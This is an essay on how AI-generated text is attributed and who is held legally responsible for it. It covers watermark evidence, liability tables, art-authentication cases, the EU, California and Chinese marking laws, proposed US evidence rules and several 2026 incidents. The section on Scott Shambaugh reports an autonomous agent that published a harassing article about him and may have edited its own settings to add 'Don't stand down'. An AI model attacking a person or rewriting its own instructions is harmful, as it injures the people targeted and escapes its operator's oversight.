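The newspaper can combine this with what it knows about the sender. If it considered a watermark 5% probable before the test, it should now consider it 78% probable. If it had instead tested every letter it received that month and put the prior probability at 1%, it should now put the probability at 41%. The examiner's report can be the same in both cases because only the prior differs.

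## What an attribution can support in holding someone responsible

The examiner's report on the Madrid letter names OpenAI as the provider. Suppose the letter falsely accuses a local builder of fraud. The builder wants to know who is responsible, but the watermark can't show that. The sender may have asked ChatGPT to invent the accusation, or may have asked it to translate a fair complaint and overlooked a sentence that the model had made harsher. The same model produced the same words in both cases, but the sender intended to deceive only in the first.

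The finding that a model produced a letter is a claim about cause. Holding someone responsible also requires showing that a person or company had a duty under a law, a contract or a set of rules, that they failed to meet it, and that the failure led to the harm. OpenAI tells users that a watermark alone does not establish who wrote or owns the content, or who is legally responsible for it.

### The further facts

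The missing facts depend on whom the claim is against:

| Who might have to answer | What the claimant needs besides the model's identity | Where the record is likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The fault was in the model at release, and reasonable care would have prevented it | The developer's test results and release history |
| Operator | What instructions, tools and permissions the operator gave the system, and how closely anyone supervised it | The operator's logs and old versions of its settings |
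| User | What the user asked for, and whether they read the result before using it | The user's account and devices |
| Publisher | Who checked the text and approved it | Editorial emails and drafts |

A company can sometimes be held responsible for an AI output without anyone identifying the model that produced it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812.

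The model's identity matters much more in a claim against its developer. If a health app recommended a dangerous dose, the patient's lawyers would have to show which model version produced the advice. They would also have to show that the fault lay in that version and not in the app maker's instructions or an outdated drug table the app supplied.

### Open weights and hosted copies

The link from model to company is weakest when the developer has published the weights. A style comparison may correctly attribute a text to Meta's Llama family, but Meta may have had no contact with anyone involved. One person may have fine-tuned the model, while one company rented out the computers and another built the app. Meta would then have no logs of the request and no way to recall that copy of the model.

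Someone who blames the original developer therefore has to separate the developer's work from later changes. An examiner can run the published weights and the adapted version on the same prompts. If the original recommends the dangerous dose in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the adapted version does so in 300, the adaptation is much more likely to be the cause. This test requires a copy of the adapted version, which its maker may have deleted.

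Closed models also run on other companies' computers. OpenAI says that watermarking of its models on Microsoft's Azure service varies by model and type of content, and refers customers to Microsoft for details. The host may have the useful logs, while the developer has the detector. An examiner who asks only the developer could get no records, and a negative result because the service never applied the watermark.

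A developer can also dispute a positive result if someone altered a marked text after the model generated it. The developer's best defence would be its stored copy of the original answer.

### What courts asked of art attributors

An attribution that was probably right cost the art dealer Joseph Duveen a lot of money. In 1920 Andrée Hahn was trying to sell a portrait to an institution in Kansas City as Leonardo da Vinci's *La Belle Ferronnière*. Duveen, who had never seen her picture, told a reporter that it was a copy and that the original was in the Louvre. Hahn sued him in New York for slander of title, a false statement that damages the value of someone's property.

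Hahn had to prove that the statement was false, that Duveen had made it with malice, and that it had cost her money. Duveen brought in famous connoisseurs, but some relied on a trained intuition that jurors could not check. The jury could not agree. Judge William Harman Black refused to dismiss the case, and wrote that an expert is no better than their knowledge. He had more respect for opinions based on facts. Duveen settled for $60,000 before a second trial. Sotheby's sold the picture in 2010 as by a follower of Leonardo.

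Thwaytes v. Sotheby's, decided in London in 2015, concerned whether Sotheby's had taken enough care in attributing a painting. Lancelot Thwaytes sold *The Cardsharps* through Sotheby's in 2006 for £42,000, after the auction house catalogued it as the work of a follower of Caravaggio. The scholar Denis Mahon then declared it a genuine Caravaggio, and an insurance valuation put it at £10 million. Thwaytes sued Sotheby's for negligence.

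The judge asked whether the specialists had examined the picture as competently as a leading auction house should, and whether they had seen anything that called for more tests. She did not decide who had painted it. The specialists had studied the picture and X-rays of it. She found that they could reasonably judge its quality too poor for Caravaggio, and Thwaytes lost the case.

These two cases suggest how to judge someone who attributes AI outputs. A teacher who publicly accuses a student of using AI after pasting one paragraph into a detector is rather like Duveen, even if the accusation is true. An examiner who kept the original file, ran suitable tests and reported their error rates could defend an honest mistake much as Sotheby's defended its catalogue entry.

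### Who could give an independent opinion

The people who know an artist's work best often have a stake in whether a work is attributed to that artist. Joe Simon-Whelan, in a lawsuit over his red Warhol, accused the Andy Warhol Foundation, which owned and sold Warhols, of rejecting pictures to protect the value of its own. The foundation denied this. After it decided to disband its authentication board, the committees that authenticated works by Jean-Michel Basquiat and Keith Haring also closed in 2012, in large part because of litigation.

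Even a critic who sells nothing can be taken to court. Kramer's *Recap of "Art, Law and Crisis of Connoisseurship Conference* describes the 1991 trial of James Beck, an art historian at Columbia University who faced up to three years in prison for criminal slander after he criticised the restoration of a sculpture in Lucca Cathedral. The Italian court acquitted him.

Courts also cannot easily replace the experts who withdraw. In 2009 a New York appeals court refused to order the Calder Foundation to authenticate stage sets that their owner attributed to Alexander Calder. It reasoned that a judge's declaration would not make the art market accept the sets as genuine.

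Like the Warhol Foundation, AI providers have both expertise and self-interest. A provider facing a claim over a harmful text benefits if its detector finds nothing, while one accusing a rival of distillation benefits from a match. Few outsiders can use the text detectors, and an expert working for an accused student would have no obvious way to access OpenAI's.

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) proposes a central verifier run by a trusted authority. Anyone could submit a text. The verifier would check it for signed metadata and, if there was none, send it to each participating provider's detector. In a less demanding version, several trusted third parties would do this instead.

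This would spare people from applying to each company, but the companies would still run the detectors. It would be safer for an independent laboratory to keep its own copy of each detector and regularly measure its error rates on texts of known origin. The laboratory should charge the same fee whatever the result. It would also need protection from lawsuits over opinions formed with reasonable care, or it might close as the art boards did.

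### Which laws require evidence of origin

The EU, California and China now require marks on AI content, but at different levels:

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
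| What the hidden mark must show | That AI generated or altered the content | The provider, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier | That AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number |

Article 50 requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI outputs. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes, or to write texts that inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

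EU legislators agreed to give systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. That date has passed, so the duty now covers older systems too. Nobody has to retroactively mark content that was available before August.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's main requirement for providers as a combination of signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

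The marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Puccetti points out that the Act doesn't define standard editing, though it may include correcting the grammar of a text that a person wrote. Puccetti also treats watermarks with longer messages as beyond the scope of Article 50, which requires only a signal of whether the content is AI-generated. A mark may still identify the provider, but the Act does not require it.

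A second exemption is more useful for establishing responsibility. The law does not require a publisher to disclose AI text on a public matter if someone has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The code's signatories must keep policies for this, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Knowing the publisher's name would often help someone harmed by the text more than a watermark would.

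The *California AI Transparency Act* is the most specific of the three laws. It requires the system's version number, either in the file or through a link to a permanent website, as far as this is feasible and reasonable. But a system can use more than one model. If an image app with one version number sends requests to several models, the mark may not identify the one that made the picture.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the other main terms. The law applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free public detection tool and require anyone who licenses their system to keep its ability to mark outputs. If a licensee disables the marks, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. This extends the duty to some hosted copies, but it would do little about someone who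 anonymously downloads open weights.

State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. An injured person can't sue under the Act. Large platforms must start showing origin data in January 2027, and camera makers must offer it from 2028. In August 2026 state senators were considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the million-user threshold and change what the hidden mark must contain.

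China requires visible labels as well as marks in a file's metadata. A provider may omit the visible label if a user asks, but must then keep a log of who received the content for at least six months. That log could connect an output to an account, which neither the European nor the Californian mark is designed to do. Chinese platforms also label a file as AI-generated if its metadata contains the mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says it is, and as suspected AI content if the platform finds other traces.

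### How courts treat the results

A court can usually treat a provider's log like any other business record, once a witness or certificate has confirmed how the company keeps it. A detector's result is closer to an expert opinion. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert to use sufficient data and reliable methods, and to apply them reliably to the case. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a non-expert runs a program and presents the result.

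The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), explains the proposal's progress and gives as an example a program that compares two artworks for similarity, as the facial recognition software did with the de Brécy Tondo.

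In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It redrafted the text so that the party offering AI evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

The note accompanying the draft lists questions that suit AI attribution well. One is whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case. ATLAS would do badly on this question if a lawyer cited its best accuracy figure in a case about a new kind of text from a new model. Other questions are what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system, for example through research licences. A provider that refused such access to its text detector would have a weaker case for admitting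 the result.

The note also advises courts to be wary of a process that nobody can explain, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Frontier models can give reasons for attributing a text to Claude or to a particular person, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the attribution.

Rule 707 may never take effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would make routine evidence such as location data harder to admit, and others worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee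 scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

Rule 707 also wouldn't apply when the parties dispute whether AI made an item. The committee has a separate draft for such disputes, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with a deepfake issue. Under the draft, a party who calls a video fake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely authentic than not.

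Pointing out that fakes are easy to make would not be enough. Furman cites an earlier case in which a federal court overturned a judgment in the defendant's favour because the defence lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", judged on all the evidence together. A watermark result with a likelihood ratio of 69 meets this standard by itself only if the probability of a mark was above about 1.4% before the test. Ontario is drafting its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

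### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 readers claimed that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* traces the accusation to phrases that critics considered typical of AI and to a detection platform's result. The magazine Granta, which published the winning stories, asked Claude about the story that later won the overall prize.

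Many people mocked Granta for this, but Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was only a few months early, since the latest models match specialised detectors. However, the prize had more than 7,800 entries. If humans had written them all, Gemini 4 Carbon would wrongly flag about 39 at its false-positive rate on recent news.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, did not use AI detectors. Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that uploading unpublished work raised concerns about ownership and consent, and that detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. The foundation interviewed all the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied AI had not been used to write the winning stories.

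No record could rule out the use of a chatbot, since a writer might have used one on another device. The best available evidence would be a version history, stored by an outside company since before anyone complained, that shows the disputed sentences being drafted and revised. The writer and the word-processing service could keep that history. The foundation could also ask shortlisted writers to deposit their drafts before it announces the winners, so that nobody has to assemble evidence after an accusation.

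Farook's statement lists the kinds of evidence without describing any of it, so outsiders have to trust the foundation's judgment, as picture owners had to trust the Warhol board's. Publishing the drafts would have been unfair to the writers, but an independent reader could have examined the drafts in private and published the reasons for the decision.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In Shambaugh's case, responsibility depended mainly on what the operator had told the agent before it published the article. The operator said that most of their messages were as short as "respond how you want" and that they had not reviewed the article. But one sentence in the statement, as reproduced by The Shamblog, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", but an examiner shouldn't have to decide such an important point from a probable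 typing error.

The agent's message log would have settled it. An old copy of the settings file would have helped show who wrote the line "Don't stand down". OpenClaw lets agents edit their own settings, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. If the operator wrote it, they had prepared the agent to be combative, but if the agent added it, the operator's failure was not checking how the agent had changed.

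Shambaugh had asked for the file's history while the operator was still unknown. The operator later deleted the virtual machine and server on which the agent ran, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The public record on GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, survived. It shows that the agent published the article eight hours into its 59 hours of activity, but it doesn't include what the operator wrote in private.

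The operator could have kept the full log, while the model providers had only fragments. OpenClaw's developers could make the software deposit a hash of each log entry with an outside service. A court could have asked GitHub or the server company for account and payment details to identify the operator. Shambaugh asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post it on one of the agent's accounts. That would prove control of the account, but not who had ordered the article.

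Naming the model would have added little to a claim against the operator. US defamation law requires some degree of fault, which is at least negligence when the plaintiff is a private person. A direct order to attack Shambaugh would be much stronger evidence of fault than poor supervision, but in either case the operator gave the agent the means to publish and told it not to ask for guidance.

It was easier to hold someone responsible for a related mistake. The technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that quoted Shambaugh saying things an AI had made up. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The Shamblog contrasts this with the agent, which nobody could trace to a person at the time. Readers could hold someone responsible for the quotations without knowing which model had invented them, because a named reporter had used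 them and a publication had printed them.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US attack on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The US military was using Maven, a targeting platform built by Palantir. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets and to match weapons to them.

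In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know exactly how the military had used the models, because Anthropic had no access to that information. He still believed the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used Claude. The objection seems right, because Amodei could say what Anthropic's policy required but had no record showing that anyone had complied.

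Later reports described more of the chain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

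That still doesn't show that Claude recommended it. Maven contains other tools, and an old image that showed a military site could have misled any of them, or a human analyst. Maven's log for this target could settle Claude's role if it recorded the input data, the component and model version that handled each step, and every output.

Responsibility also depends on the log's record of who approved the target, what warnings they saw, and how long they spent on it. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers may have worked at once, and some may have reviewed targets days earlier, so the average doesn't prove that this review was hasty. But if the log showed that an officer approved the school as a target in ten seconds, the statement "a human made the final decision" would be true but weak evidence of human judgment.

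The United States is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whatever software they use, so its responsibility does not depend on the finding about Claude. That finding would matter for any claim that Anthropic or Palantir supplied a faulty product, and for deciding what to fix.

The military and Palantir were in the best position to keep the log. The Pentagon has not published its review. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the review. When Anthropic agreed to supply Claude, it could have asked for the right to inspect the relevant records after a serious incident, but the Pentagon would have had to agree.
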